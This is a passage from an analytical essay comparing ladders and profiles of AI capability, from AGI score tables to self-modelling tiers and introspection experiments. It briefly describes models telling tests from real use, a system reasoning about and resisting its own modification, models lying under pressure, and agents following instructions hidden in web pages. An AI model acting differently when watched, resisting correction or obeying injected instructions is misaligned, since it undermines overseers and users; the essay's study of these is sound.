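| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Developers have released stronger models since, so the scores describe AI as it was a year ago. The definition also specifies tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, so graders have to use judgement and may disagree.

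GPT-5 got full marks for planning but none for long-term memory storage. Planning comes under on-the-spot reasoning and includes tasks such as arranging a 14-day trip to three cities using only the available direct flights. Long-term memory storage includes remembering a shopping list from an earlier conversation. GPT-5 also got full marks for working memory with text, so a ladder that counts the current conversation as memory is still consistent with these scores.

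Developers can work around the missing storage by giving a model a very long text to read or a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they hide the weakness. Burnell and colleagues would test a system together with its built-in tools, so an assistant with a built-in notes file could do well on memory under their scheme and badly under that of Hendrycks and colleagues. The test with the notes file is more informative for someone choosing an assistant, while the test without it is better for a researcher who wants to know whether the model itself can learn.

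Reynolds (2025) raises a more basic objection to the total in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asking whether a system that can't retain anything new should count as generally intelligent, however many points it earns elsewhere. The total is an arithmetic mean, as *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes, so a high score for speed can offset an inability to retain anything new. Multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero.

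Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, an analogy that fits multiplying component scores better than adding them. They concede that the total can mislead, since a system could score 90 with no long-term storage, and they recommend publishing the profile of scores as well.

A fixed list stops developers from choosing the domains after seeing where their model does well. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* credits the definition with this advantage, but adds that covering many domains isn't the same as coping with new conditions. A model might do well on all ten sets of familiar tasks and still fail when conditions change.

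### What a profile gains and loses

Using fewer layers doesn't settle which capabilities are basic:

| Capability | Burnell and colleagues | Fang and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Basic, in executive functions | Primitive, in memory | Separate domain |
| Planning | Basic, in executive functions | Integrative | Part of reasoning |
| Theory of mind | Composite, in social cognition | Constructed | Part of reasoning |
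| Metacognition | Basic | Integrative | Not a domain |

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) leaves metacognition outside its groups because many kinds of task draw on it.

These disagreements matter less for a profile than for a ladder. A model's planning score stays the same if planning is moved to another layer, but moving a capability to another rung of a strict ladder can change the level of every system that lacks it.

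A profile is also more useful than a total score for deciding what to do with a system. The workplace study had two language models rate how much each test item demands of 18 capabilities, such as remembering events or switching between tasks. The researchers later reduced the list to eight, partly because the two models' ratings disagreed on attention and on remembering to do something later. Someone with a profile and a list of a job's demands can compare the two. Judging by its 2025 scores, GPT-5 looks well suited to answering single mathematics questions and badly suited to following a pupil's progress for a year, unless it has an external record. Its total of 57 doesn't help with either decision. A good match is only a starting point, and Burnell and colleagues say that developers still need to test systems on the actual work.

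A drawback of profiles is that they often don't rank models in a single order. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 in every domain, so it ranks higher however the domains are weighted. But if one model is better at reasoning and another at memory, the ranking depends on which matters more to the person choosing.

This is awkward for a government that wants to apply extra rules to advanced AI, because a law has to specify which systems it covers. Requiring a minimum score in every faculty would set a clear threshold, but one weak faculty could keep an otherwise outstanding model below it, as a few weak tasks can under Levels of AGI. Using the average score instead would cover that model, but could also cover one with no lasting memory.

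Neither rule helps much with some risks. Hendrycks and colleagues define "pandemic AI" as AI that can design and produce a new virus or other pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, and say that such dangerous types of AI could arrive before or after AGI. A government worried about engineered viruses needs to test for that ability directly, even in a model that lacks unrelated abilities such as recognising a tune.

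## Ladders that end in self-modelling

The cognitive taxonomies disagree about whether metacognition is a basic ability. Other authors put self-knowledge at or near the top of their ladders, as one of the last things an AI system will achieve. Current language models don't fit these ladders well, because they already have some kinds of self-knowledge but lack others that sound easier.

### Four proposals

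Robohub's *Understanding the four types of AI, from reactive robots to self-aware beings* (2016) is an article by Arend Hintze, then an AI researcher at Michigan State University. His four types are:

1. Reactive machines, which respond to the present and keep no record of the past
2. Machines with limited memory, which keep recent observations for a short time, as a self-driving car does when it tracks the speed of the car ahead
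3. Machines with a theory of mind, which represent the thoughts and feelings of others
4. Self-aware machines, which also represent themselves

Hintze calls self-awareness "in a sense, an extension" of theory of mind, which suggests that a machine has to model minds in general before it can model its own. ConsScale, by contrast, puts self-recognition one level below models of others. Hintze's ladder has no separate level for planning. His main example of a reactive machine is the chess computer Deep Blue, although it chose its moves by working out what might happen next.

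The scheme has spread widely. IBM's *Understanding the different types of artificial intelligence* repeats it, placing ChatGPT in the second type and describing the top two types as still "strictly theoretical". It lists Netflix's recommendation engine as a reactive machine with no memory, although the engine bases its suggestions on what people have watched. IBM also expects a self-aware machine to have its own emotions, needs and beliefs, but a machine could have accurate information about its internal states without having any emotions.

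Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *The Reasoning Trap*, define five levels of situational awareness, meaning a system's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in:

| Level | Name | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Self-recognition | Identifies itself as an AI or language model |
| 2 | Context recognition | Tells contexts apart, such as a test and real use |
| 3 | Training awareness | Understands properties of its training, rewards and design limits |
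| 4 | Strategic awareness | Reasons about how its outputs affect its future existence, modification or use |
| 5 | Self-modelling | Predicts its own behaviour, models the limits of its reasoning and considers what it would do in other circumstances |

The step from level 3 to level 4 increases the risk, because a system that can reason about its own modification could try to prevent it. But level 5 doesn't obviously require level 4. A chess program could learn from its past games that it tends to lose endgames, and start avoiding them, without representing the possibility that someone might replace it.

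A much longer ladder comes from Nova Spivack, a technology entrepreneur. Spivack (2025), in *A Hierarchical Framework for Metacognitive Capability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes "eleven tiers", each building on the one before. Spivack and Jonk (2025), in *Epistemology and Metacognition in Artificial Intelligence*, number them from 0 to 11, which makes twelve:

| Tier | Name | What the system does |
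|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reactive completion | Writes fluently without representing uncertainty |
| 1 | Confidence tagging | Attaches a confidence score to its answers |
| 2 | Reflective loop | Drafts, criticises and revises |
| 3 | Training provenance awareness | Knows the limits and biases of its training data |
| 4 | Policy and code introspection | Understands the rules that constrain it |
| 5 | Episodic memory and continual fine-tuning | Remembers past interactions and learns from them |
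| 6 | Cross-model orchestration | Calls on other models or tools to fill gaps |
| 7 | Formal self-verification | Writes proofs that a machine can check |
| 8 | Adaptive ontology repair | Finds and repairs contradictions in its concepts |
| 9 | Value-aware planning | Models what the people affected by its decisions value |
| 10 | Recursive governance | Audits and upgrades its own metacognition within fixed limits |
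| 11 | Substrate-level awareness | Inspects and reconfigures its own hardware |

Not every tier builds on the one before. Automated theorem provers wrote checkable proofs long before language models, without estimating their confidence or remembering past conversations. Even the top tier has simple versions. A laptop that measures its processor's temperature and slows the processor down is monitoring and adjusting its own hardware.

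The placements of current systems are also inconsistent. In May 2025, Spivack put them mainly at tiers 0 to 3, with emerging abilities up to tier 6, and called the higher tiers theoretical. Ten days later, Spivack and Jonk listed existing proof-writing tools as examples of tier 7.

The typology of seven "rings" mentioned earlier, posted on an internet forum in December 2025, resembles a developmental ladder but isn't one. Its highest group contains monitoring one's own reasoning, reasoning about others and persisting over time. Its author says that a system may have a higher ring only in part, or imitate it. A language model, for instance, can monitor its reasoning to some extent but barely persists between conversations. The author admits that chatbots heavily influenced the scheme and that it may be badly wrong. But because it doesn't rank systems, it avoids the problems that the proof-writer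 and the laptop cause for Spivack.

### Taking the self apart

*AI Awareness* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) separates self-knowledge from metacognition and lists several parts of it, including recognising oneself, sensing one's body, knowing the limits of one's knowledge and remembering one's past. People can have some of these abilities without others. For example, some stroke patients don't realise that they have lost the use of their left side, a condition called anosognosia. The same may be true of animals. Pigeons look for more information before a difficult choice, which suggests that they monitor what they know, but they aren't among the animals usually credited with recognising themselves in a mirror, which are some primates, elephants and a few birds such as magpies.

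Researchers can separately test whether a language model knows what it is, predicts its own behaviour, reports its internal states, judges its own confidence and keeps an identity over time. Each test has to deal with the problem that a model can sound self-aware by repeating its training text, which is full of descriptions of AI systems and of people describing their thoughts. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, calls this material a "playbook" for acting like an introspective agent.

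### Knowing what one is

The best-known test of this part is the Situational Awareness Dataset, which Rudolf Laine and colleagues published in 2024. Its more than 13,000 questions test whether a model knows facts about language models, and whether it can recognise text it wrote, tell a test from real use, and follow instructions whose meaning depends on what the reader is. Such an instruction might be "Answer in French if you are a language model, and in Spanish if you are a person". All 16 models tested did better than chance, but the best one, Claude 3 Opus, was far behind a human baseline on some tasks.

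A model may answer the factual questions by repeating what it learned in training, because developers train their models to introduce themselves correctly. As Lindsey points out, a model may accurately call itself a language model without examining anything inside itself. Repetition can also produce wrong answers. Models from other companies have sometimes claimed to be ChatGPT, presumably because the internet contains so many conversations in which ChatGPT gives its name.

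The instructions are a better test because the model has to use the fact instead of reciting it. But even a correct response may show only that the model has learned one sentence about itself and can reason from it, as it could from a sentence about anyone else.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

Another way to rule out repetition is to test whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. Felix Binder and colleagues did this in *Looking Inward* (2024). According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second did.

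General text about AI can't explain this advantage, because the second model could learn from such text too. The first model must have used something that wasn't in the records the second model had. But it may not have needed a description of itself. If someone asks whether you would choose tea or coffee, you can imagine the offer and see which you pick. A model might similarly work out part of its answer and then report a property of that answer, such as whether it begins with a vowel.

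*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested more important behaviour, such as whether a model would give in to a user's objections, misuse a tool or lie under pressure. The researchers measured how often models behaved in these ways in nine evaluations and asked the models to predict their own rates. They then asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". A model's answers about agents in general predicted its behaviour just as well as its answers about itself, and other models' answers about themselves did at least as well.

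More advanced models showed no detectable advantage in knowing themselves. When they predicted behaviour better, it seemed to be because they had a better theory of how AI assistants behave. The only consistent effect of asking models about themselves was that they predicted less harmful behaviour than they did for an agent in general.

The two results are compatible, because Binder and colleagues trained the model to predict mostly simple properties of its own answers. *Strangers to Themselves* also tested training models on their own records. The models learned to make some narrow predictions, but the training changed the behaviour they were predicting, and the improvement didn't carry over to other behaviour. A company that wants to know whether its new assistant will misuse customers' passwords should therefore observe it in a simulated office, because the assistant's own forecast adds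 little.

### Reporting internal states

A model can also describe its internal state correctly for the wrong reason. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. Comsa and Shanahan had reported that a model could identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. Song and colleagues then asked models to write either a "crazy" or a "factual" sentence. The models generally reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was. A different model could infer the temperature just as well from the same text.

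*Agentic Large Language Models* reports a similar finding about grammar by Song and colleagues. They compared models' answers about whether sentences were grammatical with the probabilities that models assigned to those sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, found a way to change a model's internal state without leaving any sign in the text. The experiments, which Anthropic first published in 2025, alter activations, the numbers that a network computes between its input and its output. To find a pattern for "bread", the experimenter records the activations for the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracts the average for other words. The experimenter then adds this pattern to one layer of the network while the model answers a question about whether it detects an "injected thought".

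A response counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought and named the right concept. It also had to report the thought before writing the injected word, since otherwise it could have inferred the thought from its own output. With 50 randomly chosen words, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best injection layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one.

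In one odd failure, the model denied detecting anything after an injection of "ocean" and added that the ocean remained calm. When the injection was too strong, the model became absorbed in the concept. Injecting "dust", for example, led it to describe a speck of dust as if it could see one.

Lindsey tested whether an injection simply makes the model more likely to answer yes to anything. Injecting the same patterns didn't make it say yes more often to unrelated questions that it normally answers with no. Lindsey also tested whether the model reported injections only because doing so gave it a chance to talk about the injected concept. When the prompt invited it to discuss any concept if it detected nothing, it still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials. However, detection depended heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without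 mentioning injections, just two of 50 responses suggested that it had noticed the concept.

### Where the ability comes from

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeated the experiment on models with public parameters to look for the mechanism, and compared models at different stages of training. A version of Google's Gemma 3 with only pretraining claimed to detect a thought in 42.3% of trials without an injection and in about 40% of trials with one. We would expect this from a model that repeats how people talk about their thoughts, often saying yes regardless of what is happening inside it.

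In another open model, OLMo-3.1-32B, the ability appeared with preference training. In this stage, developers show the model pairs of answers and make the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. The table subtracts the rate of false alarms from the rate of correct detections, so a model that can't tell the difference scores about zero:

| Training | Difference, in percentage points |
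|---|---|
| Developers' version after copying example answers | −11.5 |
| Developers' version after preference training | +9.8 |
| Researchers' own preference training | +14.4 |
| The same, with the preferences shuffled | +0.6 |
| The same, with the preferences reversed | −21.8 |

The training pairs covered several subjects, and the ability appeared whichever subject the researchers left out. Training on any single subject also produced it to some extent. The model therefore didn't need examples of introspection to copy, which is some of the best evidence that it wasn't merely repeating its training examples.

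The researchers traced detection to two groups of features inside Gemma. By default, one group pushes the model towards answering no. The other responds to unusual disturbances and suppresses the first. Naming the concept relies mostly on separate mechanisms in later layers. It is less surprising than detection, because adding a pattern for bread makes a model more likely to write "bread".

Models may also detect more than they report, because developers train many of them to deny having thoughts. When the researchers removed the activation pattern behind refusals, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that even when a model denies detecting anything, the probabilities it gives to possible answers can show signs of detection.

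None of this establishes what the model detects. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) separates recognising a change in one's own state from noticing that something is odd. It compares injections with matching changes to the prompt. A model that only detects oddities should report both, while an introspective model should report only the injections. *Latent Introspection* describes evidence that models can't reliably tell injections from prompt changes, which favours the simpler explanation that they only detect oddities, something a system can do without a model of itself.

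*Can LLMs Introspect?* makes a related criticism of tests in which models learn to report a measure of their own activations. A program can predict the right labels from the input words alone, so a model could pass such a test without access to its own state.

### Judging one's own confidence

Calibration is the easiest part of self-knowledge to measure. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it compared the probability the model assigned to its answers on multiple-choice exam questions with how often those answers were right. For the pretrained model, the average gap was 0.7 percentage points. After further training to make it a better assistant, the gap rose to 7.4 points.

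That further training included learning from people's preferences, which is also the kind of training that gave OLMo the ability to detect injected thoughts. The comparison is loose because the models and methods differ, but it suggests that the same stage of training can improve one part of self-modelling and damage another, which a ladder with one rung for "self-awareness" couldn't show.

Text written before a model existed can show which questions most people find difficult, but not which ones that model will get wrong. Someone who has never met you could use the same information to guess that you know the capital of France but not the population of a Welsh village in 1840. To show that a model knows its own limits, a tester would have to find that it predicts its own errors better than another model predicts them.

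A model's "I'm not sure" is weaker evidence of self-modelling than a probability. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model may write those words only because people write them in similar contexts. It adopts Song and colleagues' standard that introspection must be more reliable, or take less computation, than observing the same state from outside.

An outside program can detect made-up answers quite well by asking a model the same question several times and checking whether the answers mean the same thing, since made-up answers tend to vary. Spivack cites an accuracy of 80% for a method of this type. The method doesn't require the model to know anything about itself. If the model could estimate equally well after one attempt whether its answer was made up, that would at least make the repeated questions unnecessary.

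### Keeping an identity over time

People have one body and one continuous set of memories, so they rarely have to ask which self they are predicting. It is less clear which self an AI system is predicting. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán et al., 2026) reports that the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes several candidates: the model, the copy running on particular hardware, the thread of a single conversation, and a "virtual instance" that can continue across conversations. If a company replaces the model behind an assistant but keeps its name and notes, the assistant is new if it is the model, but may be the same one if it is a virtual instance.

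Lindsey did find a form of continuity over a few lines of conversation. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Claude Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident. But if he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations from before the reply, the model called the word intentional.

The text was the same in both cases, so the model can't have decided by reading it. It must have used its earlier activations, much as people remember what they were about to say. This experiment is closer to everyday self-modelling than the injected-thoughts experiment, because nobody asked the model to examine its internal states.

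This continuity ends with the conversation. A notes file can carry information into the next one, such as the assistant's promise to refund a customer. The assistant will then probably treat the promise as its own, but it would do the same if another assistant had written the note. A good test of lasting identity would have to include some notes the assistant didn't write and check whether it could pick them out.

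### Does an agent need a self?

Some writers argue that an agent can't survive for long in a changing or hostile environment without actively maintaining a self. A trader, for example, has to keep adapting because her rivals try to predict her, and a strategy that used to work may stop working. Since thinking takes time and energy, she also has to decide what is worth thinking about. On this view, doing both requires an "I" that gains or loses from the results, with a boundary between it and everything else, and agents that lose that boundary don't survive for long.

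AI agents have a weakness that gives this argument some support. An agent that reads a web page may follow instructions an attacker has hidden there, as if they came from its user. An agent that does this has, in a sense, failed to separate its own goals from its surroundings. But developers could reduce the problem with software that tracks where each instruction came from, and such software needn't contain a model of the agent.

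The argument also treats maintaining oneself and modelling oneself as the same thing. A bacterium maintains itself without predicting what it will do next. Claude Opus 4.1 can sometimes tell what it meant to say, but it has no body or lasting memory of its own and plays no part in keeping itself running. Agents built from such models can already complete some tasks that would take a skilled person two working days.

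Two working days is short, and most of these tasks take place in orderly settings where nobody is trying to trick the agent, so the argument could still be right about an agent that has to look after itself for years. But that would show that lasting independence requires self-maintenance, not that self-modelling belongs at the top of a capability ladder.

A robot built at Cornell University in 2006 shows that a self-model can require few other capabilities. The robot had four legs but no information about how they were arranged. It tried a movement, measured how its body tilted, and generated several models of its body that would explain the result. It then chose its next movement to test which model was right. Once it had a good model, it used that model to work out how to walk. When the researchers shortened one of its legs, it revised the model and developed a limp that still moved it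 forward.

This robot held information about itself and used it to guide its actions, which is self-modelling in the ordinary functional sense. It had no language or theory of mind, so on Hintze's ladder it would have part of the fourth type without the third. Different parts of self-modelling therefore have different requirements. Modelling one's own body requires some way of sensing it, while predicting one's own answers may require only the ability to begin working them out. Of the five parts tested in language models, only keeping an identity between conversations clearly requires lasting memory.

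### The sceptic's reply

A sceptic can accept all of these results and still deny that language models have a self-model. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* describes most of what they say about themselves as "self-narration", which follows learned conventions for how AI systems describe their own behaviour. The best experiments rule this out, but they show narrow abilities that may have little to do with one another. Lindsey found that disowning an out-of-place word and detecting an injected thought depended most on different layers, and says the mechanisms may be shallow and specialised. A language model could have several such abilities without having a self-model, just as a car can have a thermometer, a fuel gauge and a clock without having a model of itself.

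This is a good objection to calling a model "self-aware" after it passes one test. It is a weaker objection to self-modelling in general, because human self-knowledge also has parts that can fail separately, as patients with anosognosia show. The sceptic needs to say how closely the parts must work together. A reasonable requirement is that a model use what it detects in one test to improve its performance in another. For example, it might lower its confidence in an answer after detecting an injected thought, which would be hard to explain if the parts were unconnected.

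Whether a model has any conscious experience is a separate question, which Lindsey explicitly leaves open. Chandaria and colleagues show why tests of self-knowledge can't settle it. They arrange theories of consciousness by the level of description that is decisive under each: outward behaviour, computation, physical causal structure, the living organism, or the organism together with its environment. They then combine the evidence at each level with a person's confidence in each kind of theory. For current language models, the resulting probability of consciousness ranges from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8. They stress that these figures illustrate the effect of different assumptions and are not measurements. They also hold that consciousness and intelligence are separable in principle, even if similar designs may favour both. Someone who thinks consciousness requires a living body could therefore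 keep their estimate close to zero even if a language model passed every test of self-knowledge.

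## Where the ladders agree and disagree

Self-awareness is the last of Hintze's four types of AI, but self-recognition, a simple form of it, is the lowest level in *The Reasoning Trap*. Ladders often conflict like this because their orders come from different sources, such as evolution, child development or the products on sale at the time. In the table below, a system "skips" a rung if it has a higher capability but lacks a lower one.

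| Ladder | Bottom | Top | What "above" means | Can a system skip a rung? | Evidence for the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang's five layers | Energy | Applications | Enabling dependence | No | How data centres work |
| Rogati's hierarchy | Collecting data | Deep learning | Enabling dependence | Yes, by renting a model | Work with companies |
| ChatGPT's Maslow pyramid | Power and hardware | Alignment and purpose | Priority among needs | Yes | Analogy with people |
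| Yudkowsky's levels | Code | Deliberation | Inclusion and enabling dependence | Disputed | Evolution, failures of early AI |
| Bennett's stack | Hardware | Software | Each layer limits the next | No | Theorem about a formal model |
| Dennett's tower | Natural selection | Thinking with words | Inclusion | Yes, for machines | Evolution, loosely |
| Kokotajlo's gradations | Inherited reactions | Learned ways of thinking | Power and computing cost, with some inclusion | Yes (AlphaZero) | Argument from examples |
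| Denning and Lewis's tiers | Basic automation | Aspirational AI | Learning power | Yes | Existing machines |
| ConsScale | Disembodied | Super-conscious | Acquisition, plus inclusion by rule | Yes, but it loses its level | Evolution and childhood |
| Pearl's ladder | Association | Counterfactuals | Inclusion between kinds of information | Yes, for single facts | Mathematical proof |
| Automation and driving levels | Person does everything | Machine does everything | Mainly stakes | Yes | None needed, as the levels are definitions |
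| Levels of AGI (performance) | No AI | Superhuman | Difficulty | No, on a single task | Comparison with people |
| OpenAI's stages | Chatbots | Organisations | Expected acquisition | Yes | None published |
| Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory | Narrow abilities | General intelligence | Generality | Doesn't apply | Correlations between test scores |
| Fang and colleagues' layers | Perception, attention, memory | Metacognition, planning and others | Acquisition and typical dependence | Yes | Research on human development |
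| Hintze's types | Reactive machines | Self-awareness | Not stated | Yes (the Cornell robot) | Examples |
| *The Reasoning Trap* | Self-recognition | Self-modelling | Partly stakes | Probably | Argument |
| Spivack's tiers | Fluent completion | Reconfiguring its own hardware | Enabling dependence | Yes (theorem provers) | Argument and examples |

Only Pearl's and Bennett's ladders come with proofs, and both proofs are about formal models. Of the other two "no" entries, one only reflects the need for electricity and the other just follows from how percentiles work. Where a ladder's order is a claim about how minds or machines develop, there is usually a known system that skips a rung.

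### Seven rungs that recur

Most of the ladders that rank abilities use some of the same seven rungs: substrate (energy, hardware or code), reaction, learning, memory, planning with a model of the world, modelling others, and modelling oneself. None has all seven as separate rungs. Kokotajlo starts with reaction and treats memory as part of learning, while Hintze has memory but no planning. Hardware is usually at the bottom, but Spivack's top tier is a system that can reconfigure its own hardware, because that takes far more ability than running on it.

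The ladders agree most strongly that reaction comes before learning. This is nearly true by definition, because learning changes how a creature responds, so the creature must already respond in some way. The case for putting learning before planning is weaker. Deep Blue planned many moves ahead with little learning, since its programmers had largely written and tuned the rules it used to judge positions.

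The ladders also aren't independent evidence for one order. Dennett and ConsScale's designers both started from evolution, and Kokotajlo took his inspiration from Dennett. Hintze studies the evolution of both natural and artificial intelligence, according to Michigan Public's *MSU researcher looks to biological evolution for clues to improve artificial intelligence* (2017). If they all share a mistaken picture of how minds evolved, their agreement reflects that mistake and doesn't support the order.

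### Self first or others first?

Hintze puts theory of mind below self-awareness, but ConsScale uses the opposite order, with self-recognition at level 7 and models of others at level 8. ConsScale's order is based on a theory of child development, while Hintze's is based on a conceptual argument that self-awareness extends theory of mind to oneself.

The two ladders also mean different things by "self". Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020), in *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, describe three grades of self-consciousness in animals:

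- telling changes caused by one's own movements from changes in the world, which any complex animal that moves around needs to do
- awareness of one's own body as a lasting object, which an animal plausibly needs in order to recognise a mark on itself in a mirror
- awareness of oneself as the subject of experiences, which involves turning theory of mind inward

The mirror test is the reference test for ConsScale's level 7, according to Conscious Robots, so that level matches bodily awareness. Hintze uses self-awareness to mean something closer to awareness of oneself as a subject. A creature could first recognise its body, then learn to model others, and then apply that ability to itself. In that case, ConsScale's order and Hintze's would both be right.

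Knowledge of one's own mind may not have to come after knowledge of other minds. Birch and colleagues describe an experiment with chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans in which only apes that had experienced a barrier as opaque inferred that others couldn't see through it. They used their own experience to predict someone else's. In Hintze's own example, we likewise assume that a driver honking behind us is angry because that is how we feel when we honk.

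Language models may work in the opposite direction. *Strangers to Themselves* suggests that the models predict their own behaviour mostly from a theory of how AI assistants behave, which is a model of others.

### Reward first or imitation first?

Kokotajlo puts learning from reward at level 2 and imitation at level 3. Arrabales and colleagues use the same order in ConsScale, with reinforcement learning at level 5 and imitation at level 8. Denning and Lewis put generative AI, which learns by predicting human text, one level below reinforcement learning.

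Kokotajlo's order is based on Dennett's account of evolution, in which animals learned from the results of their own actions long before they learned from words. Denning and Lewis looked at machines that engineers had already built. According to Communications of the ACM, reinforcement learning avoids the need for massive training data, which is a reason to rank it above a method that needs much of the internet. Denning and Lewis's order matches how OpenAI made ChatGPT, with text first and reinforcement learning afterwards, but not the history of the field, because AlphaZero appeared in 2017, five years before ChatGPT.

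The examples differ too. Kokotajlo's level 2 forager only goes back to the patch where she found berries. AlphaZero, Denning and Lewis's main example of reinforcement learning, also plans by looking ahead before each move. Kokotajlo would place that combination of learning from reward and planning well above level 2, as one of his readers did.

Pearl's ladder partly supports Denning and Lewis, because acting and seeing the result provides information about causes that watching alone doesn't. A simple method that acts can therefore collect more valuable information than a complicated one that only watches. Kokotajlo's order reasonably ranks methods by the computation they take, which doesn't conflict with ranking them by the information they collect.

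### Language at the top or at the bottom?

ConsScale places advanced language at level 10, the level of an adult human. OpenAI's stages begin with chatbots, and Spivack's tier 0 is a system that writes fluently without representing its own uncertainty.

Language comes late in evolution, and children react, remember and learn from reward before they talk. Arrabales and colleagues had no reason to expect machines to be different when they designed ConsScale, since the chatbots of the time were mostly descendants of ELIZA. OpenAI already had a successful chatbot when it drew up its stages in 2024 and wanted to describe what would come next, so its list starts with chatbots.

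The two groups also have different standards for language. ConsScale requires an agent to report accurately what is in its mind, so the agent must have mental contents to report. Spivack's lowest tier requires only fluent text, which a system could produce without meeting ConsScale's standard.

Language is a foundation for developers who start with a pretrained model, because models such as o1-preview reason in words. But AlphaZero chooses good moves without words, so this dependence on language is specific to one kind of design.

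### The case against a ladder of nature

Comparative psychologists, who study how behaviour differs between species, had a similar argument decades ago about the *scala naturae*, or ladder of nature, an idea that goes back to Aristotle. As Marino explains in *Has Scala Naturae Thinking Come Between Neuropsychology and Comparative Neuroscience?* (2003), this ladder goes from inanimate objects up through plants, "lower" animals, "higher" animals and humans to angels and often a god. ConsScale has much the same outline, going from an amino acid up through an earthworm, a fish, a monkey and an adult human to a being more conscious than any human.

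William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell attacked this way of thinking in 1969. *The comparative psychology of intelligence* (Macphail, 1987) describes one of their targets, the psychologist M. E. Bitterman's experiments on goldfish, turtles, pigeons, rats and monkeys. In one task, the animal learned which of two options brought a reward. The experimenter then repeatedly switched the reward between the two. Rats adapted faster with each switch, but Bitterman reported that goldfish didn't.

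Bitterman classed each performance as "ratlike" or "fishlike". Turtles were ratlike when they had to choose by position and fishlike when they had to choose by appearance. He concluded that as we "ascend the phyletic scale", new ways of adapting appear earlier in problems about position than in problems about appearance.

Hodos and Campbell replied that there is no such scale. Biologists since Darwin have arranged species as a tree, with living species at the tips of the branches. Rats and goldfish share a common ancestor, and both lineages have kept evolving since, so arranging living animals in a row can't show the order in which the ancestors of rats gained their abilities. Bitterman later retracted his claim that goldfish never improve at the task.

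AI systems have separate lineages too. GPT-4 didn't develop from AlphaZero, so comparing the two reveals little about the order in which either lineage gained its abilities. Comparing successive versions of one model, or one model at different points in its training, reveals more. Macphail argues similarly that, unless intelligence evolved in much the same way in every animal lineage, the best evidence about its evolution comes from closely related species that differ in ability.

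He also says a ladder of animal intelligence would be legitimate only if every lineage gained new mental mechanisms in the same order and each mechanism depended on all the earlier ones. We could then call one species more advanced than another even if they were only distantly related. These conditions for a strict ladder could in principle hold for machines too.

Macphail thought that experiments had found no differences in intelligence among non-human vertebrates, and that humans are more intelligent because we are born with the ability to acquire language. If he was right, a ladder of vertebrate intelligence would have two rungs, and the upper one would be language, which is where OpenAI's stages start.

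Other psychologists defended a revised ladder. Gary Greenberg, in a reply to Campbell and Hodos, argues that evolution does bring improvement, which he calls "anagenesis", and that "integrative levels" of complexity can replace the old *scala naturae*. This avoids treating goldfish as the ancestors of rats. But as Macphail notes, two species may have reached their present abilities by different paths, and a shared scale would be misleading about how either of them got there. For example, a child and a language model can both plan a birthday party, but only the child learned to want things, such as cake, before learning to plan.

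### Is a human more conscious than an octopus?

Birch and colleagues think this question "barely makes sense". They argue that animals differ in several ways that no single scale can capture, and they propose a profile with five dimensions:

- how much detail an animal consciously perceives, judged separately for each sense
- how finely it experiences things as good or bad
- how unified its experience is at one moment
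- how well its experience connects past, present and future
- how conscious it is of itself

An elephant, for example, probably has a richer experience of smell than a human but a less detailed experience of sight. Birds lack the thick bundle of nerves that joins the two halves of a mammal's brain, so their experience may be less unified. What most pigeons learn through the upper and side parts of one eye's view doesn't transfer to the other eye. Yet California scrub-jays plan ahead when deciding where to store food. To rank a jay above or below a mammal that plans less, we would have to decide how much planning matters compared with unified experience.

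Some animals may also have abilities that seem too high for their place on a ladder. In a 2019 study of cleaner wrasse, a small fish, researchers put a coloured mark on the throats of some fish. Those that could see the mark in a mirror were much more likely to scrape their throats than fish with a transparent mark or no mirror. The result is controversial, but if it holds up, a fish has passed the test for level 7 of ConsScale, which uses fish as its analogy for level 4.

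These dimensions describe experience, while most AI ladders rank abilities. The argument still applies to those ladders if the abilities vary separately, as GPT-5's uneven scores suggest.

### When the lowest rung is the hardest

Most ladders get harder towards the top, but the roboticists Hans Moravec and Rodney Brooks thought the hard part was at the bottom. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. He thought this was because evolution had been refining how animals sense and move for about a billion years, whereas abstract thought might be less than 100,000 years old.

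Brooks made a similar argument in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991). Single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, and writing only about 5,000 years ago. Brooks concluded from this timeline that language, reasoning and expert knowledge must be fairly simple once a creature can move around, sense its surroundings and survive.

How long an ability took to evolve is an unreliable measure of its difficulty. Evolution was not directed towards abilities such as writing, and an easy ability may appear late if no earlier animal had a use for it.

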